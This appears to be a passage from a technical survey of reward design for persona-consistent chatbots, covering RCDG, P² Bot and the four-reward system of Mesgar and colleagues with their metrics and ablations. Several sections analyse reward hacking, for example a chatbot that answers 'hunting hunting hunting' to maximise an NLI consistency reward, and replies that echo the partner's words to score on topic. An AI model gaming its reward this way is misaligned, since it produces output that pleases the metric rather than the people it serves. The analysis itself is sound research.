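| Rewards used | Perplexity | Similarity to human reply | Distinct-2 (×10⁻⁴) | Entailing replies | Contradicting replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 63.8 | 823 | 13.23% | 12.08% |
| Naturalness | 32.3 | 64.8 | 1078 | 14.01% | 11.32% |
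| Consistency (small classifier) | 40.9 | 60.3 | 639 | 16.98% | 7.52% |
| Consistency (BERT) | 41.3 | 59.9 | 517 | 17.13% | 7.19% |
| Both (small classifier) | 30.2 | 66.7 | 1289 | 18.71% | 5.93% |
| Both (BERT) | 29.9 | 66.9 | 1275 | 19.07% | 5.56% |

The similarity column compares the average word vector of the chatbot's reply with that of the recorded human reply. Distinct-2 scores are multiplied by 10,000, so 823 means 0.0823.

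Training with the BERT consistency reward alone raised the share of entailing replies from 13.23% to 17.13% and cut contradictions by two fifths, but everything else got worse. Perplexity rose from 34.5 to 41.3, and distinct-2 fell from 823 to 517. On distinct-2 and similarity, the trained chatbot was almost as poor as the weakest system in the paper, a comparison chatbot that never saw a persona and scored 473 and 59.8.

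This only partly fits the definition of reward hacking. The proxy rose while the text got worse in ways the reward did not measure, but contradictions probably did become rarer, as the designers wanted.

Song and colleagues print no replies from these runs, so we can only infer what went wrong with them. Reciting the persona can't fully explain the loss of variety, because only about four more replies in every hundred entailed a persona fact than before. Such a small shift could hardly remove more than a third of the variety. Neutral replies made up about 76% of the output, against 75% without rewards, so they probably became more repetitive too. The cause may be the effect seen in the hand-worked REINFORCE update, where punishing a contradiction mostly benefited the bland reply.

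Replacing the small network with BERT, a more accurate classifier, improved entailment by 0.15 points but made the text less diverse, cutting distinct-2 from 639 to 517. BERT may have given more confident scores, which would push the chatbot harder towards the same few approved replies, but Song and colleagues did not test this. They report a single figure for each setting, so part of the gap could be due to chance. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a better NLI classifier would have prevented the loss of diversity. The classifier scores consistency, and scoring it more accurately doesn't help detect dull replies.

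Adding the naturalness reward reversed the damage. Perplexity fell to 29.9 and distinct-2 rose to 1275, both much better than their starting values, and the difference between the two NLI classifiers almost vanished. The fixed NLI classifier gives a recited fact the same high score however often the chatbot repeats it. The naturalness reward is adversarial, so it can respond to repetition. If the chatbot overuses a phrase, the classifier behind this reward learns to recognize the phrase as a mark of machine writing, and the reward for it drops.

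More surprisingly, consistency also improved. The naturalness reward alone raised entailment by 0.8 points and the BERT consistency reward alone by 3.9, but together they raised it by 5.8. One possible reason is that Dialogue NLI contains only human-written sentences and small alterations of them. An NLI classifier trained on it is probably more reliable on human-sounding replies, so keeping the chatbot's language natural may also have made the consistency reward more accurate.

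Song and colleagues don't say whether the ablation runs included the supervised updates, although their published procedure has them in every round. If the runs did include them, training on human replies was not enough to keep the consistency reward from degrading the text. The paper also reports results for only one weighting of the two rewards, 0.4 and 0.6, so it's unclear how much weight the naturalness reward needed, or how close the chosen weights were to the point where the text starts to degrade.

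### RCDG against other chatbots

Song and colleagues compared the full system with six supervised or adversarially trained chatbots. The table shows the three most useful comparisons. DeepCopy can copy words from the persona, and the Transformer has the architecture that most later language models use.

| System | Entailing replies | Contradicting replies | Perplexity | Distinct-2 (×10⁻⁴) | Human rating (0 to 2) |
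|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.00% | 1.16% | | | |
| No persona | 8.37% | 12.94% | 34.8 | 473 | 0.84 |
| DeepCopy | 14.62% | 12.17% | 42.8 | 863 | 1.10 |
| Transformer | 14.20% | 9.00% | 28.1 | 1505 | 1.12 |
| RCDG (BERT) | 19.07% | 5.56% | 29.9 | 1275 | 1.20 |

RCDG had the most entailing replies, 19.07% against 14.62% for DeepCopy, and the fewest contradictions, 5.56% against 9.00% for the Transformer. It was still far from the human figures. The Transformer, trained without the rewards, produced more varied text and had a lower perplexity. The paper does not show how the same rewards would affect a Transformer, though Song and colleagues suggest a stronger chatbot as a next step.

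Five human judges scored 100 replies from each system. RCDG's lead over the Transformer, 1.20 to 1.12, is small enough to be due to chance. The scores are also an imprecise measure of quality, because judges gave a reply 0 whether it contradicted the persona, missed the point or was ungrammatical.

The sample replies show RCDG at its best. In one, the persona is a 12-year-old girl, and the partner gives an age of 24 and asks for hers. RCDG and DeepCopy give the right age, while the Transformer answers "30" and another chatbot answers 32. In a second sample, RCDG correctly names country as its favourite music and asks the partner the same question. In both cases the partner has just asked about a persona fact, so stating it is the right thing to do. Neither reward depends on the partner's message, so a sample in which the partner talks about something else would have been more revealing.

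### How far to trust the judge

All the consistency percentages come from a third NLI classifier, DIIN. Song and colleagues thought it unfair to evaluate the system with the BERT classifier that had supplied the reward. DIIN has a different design, but it was trained on the same Dialogue NLI data, where it scored 88.8%.

The reward and test classifiers are trained on the same data, so they can learn the same mistakes. Welleck and colleagues matched some utterances to a persona fact merely because they contained its key word. If a speaker whose persona includes a dog complained about a neighbour's dog, the complaint could be labelled as entailment. Classifiers trained on many such labels would learn to treat the word "dog" as evidence, and a chatbot could then raise both its reward and its test score by mentioning dogs.

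The system also combines DIIN's labels using a rule that favours entailment. A reply counts as entailing if it entails any persona fact, and as contradicting only if it entails none and contradicts at least one. "I have two dogs and i'm 50" would therefore count as entailing for a persona with two dogs and a different age.

Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, measured how misleading a classifier can be when it scores replies it helped choose. They trained a detector of self-contradictions and used it to choose among 40 candidate replies from BlenderBot, a large Facebook chatbot. Contradictions fell from 29.0% to 1.1% as measured by the detector, but only from 31.8% to 25.6% as measured by human judges. The problem is milder for RCDG, because different models provided the reward and the evaluation, but they shared data, so its scores could still be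 inflated. Nie and colleagues also found that a detector trained on Dialogue NLI was right only 75% of the time on conversations between people and chatbots, half of which ended in a contradiction. Training on their own, more varied data raised this to 85%.

In RCDG's favour, DIIN found contradictions in only 1.16% of human replies, so it rarely raises false alarms on ordinary PersonaChat text.

The size of the measured gain depends heavily on the judge. *Generate, Delete and Rewrite* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a later paper with the same lead author, scored a set of chatbots with both DIIN and BERT. The two models were almost equally accurate on Dialogue NLI, but DIIN classified 14.2% of the Transformer's replies as entailment and BERT only 9.5%. That gap is slightly larger than RCDG's lead over DeepCopy. The Transformer also ranked fifth of seven with DIIN but second with BERT.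 Human annotators, who judged only whether a reply was consistent with the persona, accepted 38.8% of its replies. The paper's own system ranked first with every judge. It used no reinforcement learning. It masked words that an NLI model had identified as inconsistent, then rewrote the reply. The paper did not compare it with RCDG.

Song and colleagues justify using an NLI model as a judge by citing *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2019), but that paper offers weak support. Its best model agreed with human labels on 55.3% of Reddit replies and 49.8% of replies to film dialogue. The paper also measured whether a reply fitted the conversation rather than a persona.

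Song and colleagues asked people to compare the systems for consistency, but found no statistically significant difference, because the judges labelled most of the replies neutral. They then used human ratings to check DIIN instead. Five people rated 150 pairs of reply and persona from each of DIIN's three categories, on a scale from 0 for definite contradiction to 4 for definite entailment. More than half of the pairs that DIIN had called entailing averaged at least 2.5, and most of the neutral ones averaged 2. People therefore agreed moderately with DIIN's categories, but this doesn't show that they would find RCDG more consistent than the Transformer. If the true contradiction rates were 5.56% and 9.00%, a human comparison would need about 900 replies from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

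## Rewarding mutual perception: P² Bot

RCDG's rewards did not take into account what the partner said. A few months later, *You Impress Me* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presented P² Bot, short for Persona Perception Bot. Its main reward depends on how much both speakers reveal about themselves over a conversation, which Liu and colleagues call mutual persona perception. In the paper's opening example, from PersonaChat, one speaker asks, "Seen any good movies lately?" and the other's answer reveals that they are more of a writer than a film-goer. The question helped to bring out this persona fact.

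The idea comes from cognitive science. *Brain-to-brain coupling* (Hasson, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that recorded the brain activity of someone telling an unrehearsed true story, and then of people listening to the recording. The listeners' activity mostly followed the speaker's after a delay, but in some regions it ran ahead, as though they were predicting the next words. The more their activity ran ahead, the better they understood the story. The match between the brains largely disappeared when the story was in a language the listener didn't know. Liu and colleagues conclude that understanding between speakers is essential to good chat. That conclusion goes well beyond this experiment, in which the listeners never spoke, but the experiment does suggest checking that any measure of understanding gives a lower score when the listener doesn't understand.

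### A chatbot that interviews its partner

Two years before P² Bot, Zemlyanskiy and Sha (2018), in *Aiming to Know You Better Perhaps Makes Me a More Engaging Dialogue Partner*, had scored replies by how much they help to uncover the partner's persona. They compare their chatbot to a job interviewer. It has a list of possible facts about the partner and knows how many are true, but not which. Their DiscoveryScore is the amount of uncertainty that a conversation removes:

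$$\text{DiscoveryScore} = \mathbb{H}[P(F)] - \mathbb{H}[P(F \mid h)]$$

Here $F$ is the set of true facts and $h$ is the conversation. The entropy $\mathbb{H}$ measures uncertainty. It is highest when all possibilities are equally likely and zero when one is certain.

Suppose exactly one of four possible facts is true. Each starts with a probability of 25%, so the entropy is 2 bits. The partner then mentions playing the piano, which raises the probability of "I play piano" to, say, 85% and leaves 5% for each of the others. The entropy drops to 0.85 bits, so the conversation scores 1.15. An answer such as "I'm doing okay" fits all four facts equally well and scores nothing. Mentioning the piano again can add only part of the remaining 0.85 bits.

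Zemlyanskiy and Sha used simulation rather than reinforcement learning to choose replies. At each turn, their chatbot writes 100 candidate replies, tries each one in 10 simulated exchanges with a second chatbot that plays the human, and sends the one with the highest expected score. An ordinary persona chatbot would be a poor simulated human because it tends to reveal its persona facts whatever the other speaker says. It might respond to "Hmm... Thank you" with "I was born in Russia", and then a pointless remark would score as well as a good question. They therefore added a default option that corresponds to no persona fact, and trained the simulated human on film subtitles as well as PersonaChat.

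People then had at least 100 conversations with each of several chatbots. Choosing replies by DiscoveryScore raised the best persona model's engagingness rating from 3.73 to 4.27 out of 5. A chatbot without a persona gained 0.41, and an older persona model gained 0.18, which could be chance. Many judges commented that the chatbot seemed "genuinely interested" and asked a lot of questions.

The chatbot also asked some questions twice. In a sample conversation it asks, "Do you have any hobbies?", learns that its partner plays the piano, and replies, "That is cool. Do you have any hobbies?" This is probably because the simulated human's answer depends only on its facts and the latest message. It has no record of having answered before, so it may well give a different fact the second time.

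### The Transmitter and its practice partner

P² Bot has two parts. The Transmitter writes the replies, and the Receiver scores how well each utterance matches its speaker's persona.

The Transmitter starts from GPT, the pretrained language model that TransferTransfo also used. Liu and colleagues first gave it two passes of supervised training on PersonaChat. As in TransferTransfo, they also trained it to tell the real next utterance from a randomly chosen one. When P² Bot chooses among finished candidates, it gives this classifier's log-probability a weight of 0.9 and the average log-probability of the words a weight of 0.1.

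Liu and colleagues then trained the Transmitter through self-play, an approach modelled on the negotiation chatbots of 2017. One copy of the Transmitter stays fixed and plays the user, while the other learns. The fixed copy's opening line comes from the dataset, because the model rarely writes a good one without prior conversation. The two copies then take turns until each has had three. The learner samples its replies word by word, and REINFORCE updates it, using the batch's average reward as the baseline. Every word in a reply gets the same multiplier, which makes the feedback coarser than RCDG's scoring of half-finished replies.

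The self-play phase lasted only 2,000 dialogues, with a learning rate about a sixtieth of the one used in supervised training. Liu and colleagues describe no supervised updates or KL penalty during this phase, so the small steps and short run may be much of the reason the language stayed intact.

### How the Receiver learns without labels

RCDG's consistency reward relied on the labelled sentence pairs of Dialogue NLI. The Receiver learns without such labels, using PersonaChat's existing record of which persona each speaker had.

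The Receiver contains two BERT encoders, one for utterances and one for persona facts. Each encoder turns a sentence into a single vector of length $d$ by averaging the vectors of its words. Stacking the vectors of a speaker's $N$ utterances gives a matrix $H$, and stacking those of the $L$ persona facts gives a matrix $W$. The relevance matrix is

$$U = \frac{H W^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

and its entry in row $n$ and column $k$ measures how closely utterance $n$ matches fact $k$.

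No one has marked which utterance goes with which fact. For each conversation, training compares the speaker's real persona with a distractor, a persona drawn at random. The Receiver computes an overall score for each, $c_{\text{real}}$ and $c_{\text{random}}$, and training lowers the loss

$$\max(0,\; 0.4 + c_{\text{random}} - c_{\text{real}}) + 0.0001\,|U|_1$$

The first term reaches zero once the real persona scores at least 0.4 higher than the distractor. If the real persona scores 0.9 and the distractor 0.7, the term is 0.2, and training pushes the two scores further apart. The second term adds up the absolute values in the matrix and keeps most of them near zero, because an utterance usually relates to one persona fact or none.

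To get an overall score, the Receiver must reduce each row of the matrix to one number. A plain average would encourage every utterance to match every fact in the real persona. Liu and colleagues use a weighted average instead:

$$\text{Agg}(u) = \frac{\sum_k e^{u_k/\tau}\, u_k}{\sum_k e^{u_k/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ falls steadily from 10 to 0.5 during training. One persona in the paper is a famous streamer who is allergic to water, helped design StarCraft and is building a robot. Suppose that "I'm busy with my robot project" scores 2 against the robot fact and 0 against the other three. At a temperature of 10, the combined score is 0.58, close to the plain average of 0.5. At 0.5, it is 1.90, close to the maximum of 2. Starting high makes sense because it would be risky to rely only on an untrained Receiver's best match, which is little more than a guess.

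The overall score $c$ is the average of these row scores across the conversation. During self-play, the Receiver scores each utterance separately.

Liu and colleagues tested the Receiver by giving it a dialogue and having it pick the speaker's persona out of 32. It was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a simple retrieval method. When the personas were reworded, the Receiver's accuracy fell to 78.2% and the retrieval method's fell to 9.7%. The Receiver also linked "I volunteer at the local pool" to "I love being in the water", so it recognizes related meanings as well as copied words.

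### How a question earns credit

The reward for a reply is

$$R = 0.4\,R_1 + 0.1\,R_2 + 0.5\,R_3$$

$R_1$ measures language style as the average log-probability of the reply's words under a GPT language model that doesn't see the conversation. $R_2$ measures coherence as the log-probability that the reply is the real next utterance, according to the Transmitter's own classifier. $R_3$ is the perception reward.

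Call the partner's three utterances $a_1, a_2, a_3$ and the learner's $b_1, b_2, b_3$. The partner speaks first. Let $r$ be the Receiver's score for an utterance against the persona of whoever said it. With a discount of 0.5, the perception rewards for the learner's three replies are

$$R_3(b_1) = r(b_1) + \tfrac{1}{2} r(a_2) + \tfrac{1}{4} r(b_2) + \tfrac{1}{8} r(a_3) + \tfrac{1}{16} r(b_3)$$

$$R_3(b_2) = r(b_2) + \tfrac{1}{2} r(a_3) + \tfrac{1}{4} r(b_3)$$

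$$R_3(b_3) = r(b_3)$$

In P² Bot, each reply's reward is its own score plus a share of the scores of later utterances, and that share halves with each utterance. The 2016 self-play system gave every turn the total score for the whole conversation, including earlier turns.

The table shows some possible first exchanges. For simplicity, an utterance scores 1 if it reveals a persona fact and 0 otherwise, and no utterance after the first exchange reveals one.

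| Learner's first reply | Partner's answer | $R_3(b_1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| "that sounds nice" | "yes, it was" | 0 |
| "what are your hobbies?" | "i play the guitar" | 0.5 |
| "i have two dogs" | "cool" | 1.0 |
| "i have two dogs, do you have any pets?" | "yes, i have a cat" | 1.5 |

The question about hobbies reveals nothing about the learner but still earns half of the partner's score, even if the partner would have mentioned the guitar anyway. Over many samples, credit for what the partner would have said anyway cancels out because other replies would earn it too, so training favours questions only to the extent that they draw more out of the partner than other replies do.

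The reward for talking about oneself is twice the reward for getting the partner to do so, and a reply that does both receives the highest reward. A question on the last turn receives no perception reward because the simulation stops before the partner can answer.

Coherence has little weight in comparison. If a reply became so off-topic that the classifier's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the total reward would drop by only 0.22. A rise of 0.44 in the perception reward would offset that, which is about the gap between real and random personas that the Receiver is trained to produce.

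### What improved

Liu and colleagues added the rewards one at a time and tested each version on the reworded personas.

| Version | Hits@1 | F1 | BLEU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no persona | 65.5 | 17.77 | 0.57 |
| Supervised | 68.7 | 18.14 | 0.56 |
| + language style | 68.4 | 18.32 | 0.60 |
| + coherence | 68.6 | 18.41 | 0.61 |
| + perception (P² Bot) | 68.6 | 19.08 | 0.75 |

The perception reward accounts for most of the improvement. The full system's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.07 over five training runs, so the total gain of 0.94 is unlikely to be due to variation between runs. Liu and colleagues call the gains in F1 and BLEU very small, but they cite the relative rise in BLEU as evidence that the perception reward works.

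The first row makes the gains harder to interpret, because giving the supervised chatbot its persona raised F1 by only 0.37 and left BLEU about the same. The perception reward then added 0.67 to F1, nearly twice as much as the persona did. Since F1 and BLEU barely change when a chatbot is given its persona, they are a poor guide to how well it uses one. The reward may have taught P² Bot to bring up persona facts as often as the crowdworkers did, or it may have changed the length or style of its replies in a way that raises word-matching scores.

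The experiment also has no version trained on the perception reward alone. For RCDG, a run with a single reward produced less varied text, but Liu and colleagues report no measure of variety such as distinct-2. It's therefore unclear whether the perception reward also reduces variety and, if so, whether the other two rewards restore it.

P² Bot did well against the two leading ConvAI2 entries, TransferTransfo and the human-evaluation winner, Lost in Conversation. On the original personas, it scored an F1 of 19.77, compared with 19.09 for TransferTransfo. On the reworded personas, it led Lost in Conversation by 2.25 points, but the supervised version already led by 1.31 points, so more than half of the lead came before reinforcement learning.

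Crowdworkers also rated 200 sampled replies. They gave a reply 1 if it was only grammatical, 2 if it also fitted the context, 3 if it was interesting as well, and 4 if it was consistent with the persona.

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransferTransfo | 41.7% | 25.3% | 28.7% | 4.3% | 1.956 |
| Lost in Conversation | 26.3% | 48.7% | 22.0% | 3.0% | 2.017 |
| P² Bot | 18.9% | 26.3% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 2.621 |

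This lead is large and statistically significant, but much of it comes from the top grade. If every 4 counted as a 3, the lead over Lost in Conversation would shrink from 0.60 to 0.37, which still leaves P² Bot ahead on the other qualities. The crowdworkers did not rate the supervised version, so the ratings can't show how much of the lead is due to the rewards. The same comparison is missing from a later test in *COSPLAY* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022), where P² Bot beat TransferTransfo 3.98 to 3.64 on engagement and 4.31 to 3.83 on consistency. Xu and colleagues also criticize this whole line of work for making chatbots egocentric.

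The sample replies are mostly good. When a partner mentions four hours of hard exercise a day, P² Bot answers in its persona as a robot builder, "I do not exercise at all. I'm busy with my robot project." The human reply in the dataset makes the same two points. In a weaker sample, the partner asks which video game the speaker plays and mentions knitting to relax. P² Bot names a type of game, then says it likes skinny jeans, which fits its persona but is unrelated to what the partner said. The human speaker also changed the subject to appearance at this point, but did so by asking the partner a question.

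### Loops, redundant questions and a failed reward

Liu and colleagues report two faults but don't say how common they were. After some rounds of training, the self-play conversations could fall into repeated cycles, as they had in work from 2016. P² Bot also sometimes asked redundant questions, which Liu and colleagues suspect was due to badly chosen reward settings.

The form of the reward could encourage both faults, whatever the settings. The Receiver scores each utterance independently of earlier ones, so stating a fact for the third time brings the same reward as stating it for the first.

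The reward formula for the learner's first reply includes the scores of five utterances. If each score is 1, the reward is 1.94, whether the speakers reveal five different facts or keep repeating the same two. DiscoveryScore rewards repetition less, because a fact the chatbot already has removes hardly any uncertainty.

The other rewards do little to discourage repeated questions. The language-style reward doesn't depend on the conversation, so a well-formed question gets the same score however often the chatbot asks it. The coherence classifier takes the conversation into account, but it learned to reject random utterances, and a repeated question is usually on topic.

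People do notice such questions. Dinan and colleagues examined why human judges rated the TransferTransfo team's ConvAI2 entry below Lost in Conversation. They found that it began a reply with a question word 107 times in 100 conversations, compared with 12 times for people, and they tentatively blame the excess for the lower ratings. One competition chatbot asked what its partner did for a living after the partner had already mentioned working on computers, and got the answer "I just told you silly". Curious chatbots can still be more engaging, as the earlier finding suggests, since a chatbot can ask too few questions or too many. But the ratings of P² Bot covered single replies, which makes loops and repeated questions hard to detect.

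Liu and colleagues also tried using F1 as the reward and called the result "far from satisfactory". One possible problem is that F1 can reward nonsense. Dinan and colleagues found that the nonsense sentence from ConvAI2 scores 20.5 on the validation data that Liu and colleagues used, which is higher than P² Bot's best F1 of 19.77. Liu and colleagues give no details of the failed run, so it is unknown whether it ended in similar nonsense. F1 is also hard to use in self-play, because once the simulated conversation leaves the recorded one, there is no human reply to compare with.

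### What the Receiver measures

In the formulas for P² Bot's mutual persona perception reward, the "impression" a speaker makes is the Receiver's encoding of the utterance, and the partner plays no part in it. The reward's name suggests that each speaker forms a picture of the other, and Liu and colleagues describe it that way: when one speaker mentions being a writer, the other gets the impression that this person writes. But neither copy of the Transmitter has to state, remember or use what it has learned about the other, and no experiment tests whether it could.

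The reward therefore fails the check suggested by the brain recordings. If the partner understood nothing, the score for "i have two dogs" would stay the same, because it depends only on that sentence and the speaker's persona. The partner's confusion would matter only indirectly, through less revealing answers. Zemlyanskiy and Sha's chatbot comes closer to modelling perception because it keeps an explicit estimate of which facts about the partner are true.

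It is also doubtful that the Receiver measures consistency. Xu and colleagues describe it as a consistency reward, but its training only requires it to tell a speaker's persona from a random one. Suppose the real persona includes "i have two dogs" and the distractor is about skiing and nursing. The reply "I've never had a dog" contradicts the real persona but is much closer to it in topic than to the distractor. People seldom contradict their personas in PersonaChat, so the training data contains few examples that would teach the Receiver to score such a reply low. An on-topic contradiction might therefore earn a high perception reward. This is an inference from the training method, and Liu and colleagues report no test that would settle it.

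Suitable tests of persona consistency already existed. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning* (2019), which Liu and colleagues cite, introduced the C score, which uses an NLI model to compare a reply with each persona fact, adding 1 for entailment and subtracting 1 for contradiction. For a persona who owns a dog, "I have two dogs" would score +1 and "I've never had a dog" −1. *Will I Sound Like Me?*, which appeared in the same month as P² Bot, reports this score and also counts how often a model ranks a contradictory reply first.

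The human ratings can't resolve this either. A 4 meant that a reply was consistent with the persona, but the scale had no grade for contradictions, so a lively reply that contradicted the persona could still get a 3. A more direct test would be to give the Receiver two personas that differ in one fact, such as an age of 40 or 50, and check whether it can identify the speaker's.

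## Four rewards in balance: the system of Mesgar and colleagues

P² Bot's perception reward may give a high score to a false statement about the right topic. Mesgar and colleagues, who presented their system at the EACL conference in April 2021, returned to an NLI classifier, which is trained to tell "I have two dogs" from "I've never had a dog". They combined its score with scores for relevance, fluency and repetition. They started with the reply generator from TransferTransfo, the chatbot that gave its age as 50 when its persona's age was 40. They gave it three passes of supervised training on PersonaChat, then one pass of reinforcement learning.

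### The four sub-rewards

The total reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = 0.4\,R_1 + 0.16\,R_2 + 0.22\,R_3 + 0.22\,R_4$$

$R_1$ measures consistency with the persona:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(E_i - 2\,C_i\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of persona facts, and $E_i$ and $C_i$ are the NLI classifier's scores for entailment and contradiction between the reply and fact $i$. A contradiction costs twice as much as an entailment earns. The classifier got 89.5% of the Dialogue NLI test set right, about the same as RCDG's BERT classifier, and 93.6% of the subset with confirmed labels.

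$R_2$ measures whether the reply stays on topic. It is the cosine similarity between a vector for the reply and a vector for the last utterance:

$$R_2 = \cos(v_{\text{reply}},\, v_{\text{last}})$$

Unlike RCDG's two classifiers, this makes the partner's message part of the reward. But the formula only measures how similar the response is to that message. Repeating the message word for word would earn the maximum of 1, and a good, relevant answer in different words would earn less.

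$R_3$ measures fluency. It is a rescaled version of the average log-probability of the reply's $m$ words under a separate language model:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_{\text{LM}}(w_j \mid w_{<j})$$

The separate model is GPT, fine-tuned on about 237,000 PersonaChat utterances. Before fine-tuning, it predicted casual chat poorly, with a perplexity of 108.3 on held-out utterances. Fine-tuning lowered this to 10.0.

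$R_4$ falls as the share of repeated words rises:

$$R_4 = 1 - \frac{\text{repeated words}}{\text{all words}}$$

None of the four rewards requires a human reply for comparison, so the chatbot can earn a reward for a good answer that no crowdworker wrote.

### Averaging over facts or taking the best one

RCDG took the highest entailment score for any fact and subtracted the highest contradiction score. Averaging over the facts instead gives quite different results. The table assumes a persona with five facts and a classifier that is always right and fully confident, so every score is 0 or 1.

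| Reply | Average over facts | Best fact (RCDG) |
|---|---|---|
| States one fact | 0.2 | 1 |
| States two facts | 0.4 | 1 |
| Unrelated to the persona | 0 | 0 |
| Contradicts one fact | −0.4 | −1 |
| States one fact and contradicts another | −0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows an advantage of the new formula. Because the penalty is doubled, the true half of "i have two dogs and i'm 50" no longer cancels the false half.

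The second row shows a drawback of averaging. RCDG's reward stops rising once a reply states one fact, but the average rises with every fact the chatbot adds, so a reply that recited all five would score 1.

Averaging also shrinks the consistency score relative to the others. After weighting, stating one of five facts adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to the total reward, and contradicting one subtracts 0.16. Raising the cosine similarity from 0.3 to 0.8 also adds 0.08, so echoing the partner's words can offset half the penalty for a false statement. The penalty shrinks further as the persona gets longer, although stating the wrong age is just as serious an error with eight facts as with four.

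### Training with a critic

Mesgar and colleagues chose an actor-critic method because REINFORCE tends to be slow and unstable when the reward arrives only at the end of a reply. The actor is the chatbot. The critic is a predictor that estimates how much reward the chatbot can expect from its current position, and this estimate replaces REINFORCE's fixed or running-average baseline. In its basic form, the update is

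$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\sum_{t}\big(R - V(s_t)\big)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the persona, the conversation and the words written so far, and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction. The critic trains alongside the chatbot to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that follow.

Suppose replies to a question about pets usually earn 0.6, because the persona mentions dogs, while replies to "hi there" usually earn 0.2. A running-average baseline would settle at about 0.4. A poor answer about pets that earns 0.5 is above this baseline, so the update makes it more likely, while a good greeting that earns 0.3 becomes less likely. A critic that has learned to predict 0.6 and 0.2 for the two situations reverses both updates. REINFORCE would reach the same result over enough samples, since a baseline doesn't change the average gradient, but with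 the critic, fewer updates point the wrong way just because a question was easy or difficult.

With all other settings the same, the actor-critic version's reward curve converges faster and with less noise than the other method's. The curves only track the reward, so they don't show which method produced better conversation. If the reward is flawed, a faster, steadier method will also learn to exploit its flaws sooner.

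A critic can also harm training, and one of the weightings that Mesgar and colleagues tried may be an example. It sets all four weights to zero, so every reply gets a reward of zero. REINFORCE without a baseline would then leave the chatbot unchanged, but this weighting has an F1 of 2.04, while every other weighting has at least 12.77. The appendix does not comment on this result. One possible explanation is that the critic's early predictions were wrong, and with $R = 0$ those errors alone drove the updates. Training the critic may also have damaged the chatbot directly, if the two shared a network. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a separate network for their summarization model's critic because its updates could otherwise partly destroy the pretrained model early in training.

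### One reward at a time

In the appendix, Mesgar and colleagues also report training the chatbot on a single sub-reward. When they used $R_1$ alone, the chatbot's responses collapsed into repetition. In a sample conversation, it answers "hunting hunting hunting" to everything its partner says.

This chatbot scored best of all on the measure that its reward targets. The NLI classifier found entailment in 34.02% of its pairs of reply and persona fact, compared with 14.14% for the balanced reward. With five facts, that is about 1.7 entailed facts per reply. But its repetition rate was 36.20%, compared with 9.61% for the balanced reward. That average is bad, though the sample reply, one word said three times, is much more repetitive.

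This fits the definition of reward hacking better than RCDG's single-reward run does. RCDG trained on consistency alone became duller, but its contradictions fell by two fifths. The chatbot here contradicted its persona more often than the balanced version, despite the doubled penalty. Because $R_1$ is a sum, a policy that makes many mostly correct claims about the persona can earn more than one that makes fewer, even if it is also wrong more often.

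The classifier's training data helps to explain why a bare noun could earn a high score. The human-written sentences that Welleck and colleagues used probably include some that mention "hunting" and are paired with a persona fact about hunting, but none that only repeat the word three times. A classifier trained on these sentences therefore had no examples from which to learn that such a reply is not a statement.

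The collapse was also more severe than in RCDG, perhaps because the two systems used human replies differently. Song and colleagues describe supervised updates in every round of training. Mesgar and colleagues finished supervised training before they introduced the rewards, which then had to keep the language intact.

Training on fluency alone led to the opposite shortcut. The classifier labelled 99.35% of pairs neutral, 0.46% entailing and 0.20% contradicting. The chatbot almost never mentioned its persona, so it had little chance to contradict it. $R_3$ depends on neither the persona nor the conversation, and the most probable sentences in casual chat are likely ones that anybody could say. Training on the repetition score alone had a similar effect, with 95.90% neutral pairs and repetition down to 1.62%.

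| Sub-reward used | F1 | Entailing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 16.34 | 34.02% |
| Fluency | 12.77 | 0.46% |
| Repetition | 17.91 | 3.53% |
| All four, balanced | 20.75 | 14.14% |

The balanced reward discourages both shortcuts. Under the formulas above, mentioning one fact out of five adds 0.08, while saying a single word three times subtracts about 0.15 through $R_4$, so the penalty for "hunting hunting hunting" outweighs the gain. A neutral reply avoids the contradiction penalty but misses the 0.08 for mentioning a fact.

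The main score for consistency in the paper, called PC, does not make that distinction. It is

$$\text{PC} = 100\,\frac{N_e - N_c + N_n}{N}$$

where $N_e$, $N_c$ and $N_n$ are the numbers of entailing, contradicting and neutral pairs and $N$ is their total. A neutral pair counts as much as an entailing one. Since the three numbers add up to $N$, PC is just 100 minus twice the percentage of contradictions. By this formula, the fluency-only chatbot with its 0.20% would score 99.6, while human replies, taken from other PersonaChat dialogues, scored 96.89. The appendix prints PC values on a different scale, on which a neutral pair earns roughly half as much as an entailing one, so they can't be compared with the PC values in the main results.

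### Choosing the weights

To find a balance, Mesgar and colleagues tried about thirty weightings and kept the one with the highest F1, measured on a tenth of the training dialogues that they had left out of the reinforcement learning. These are some of the results:

| Consistency | Topic | Fluency | Repetition | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 20.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 19.56 |
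| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 18.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 20.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 16.37 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 19.90 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 16.98 |

The winning weights appear twice, with scores 1.19 apart. Unless one line is a misprint, two runs with identical weights can differ by that much, and twelve other weightings score between the two. In the bottom three lines, moving 0.05 from consistency to fluency raises F1 by 3.5 points, and moving another 0.05 loses almost all of that gain. The sub-rewards are unlikely to interact that sharply, so much of the difference is probably noise between runs. The search shows that using all four scores usually beats using one, but it can't show that 0.16 is a better weight for topic than 0.20.

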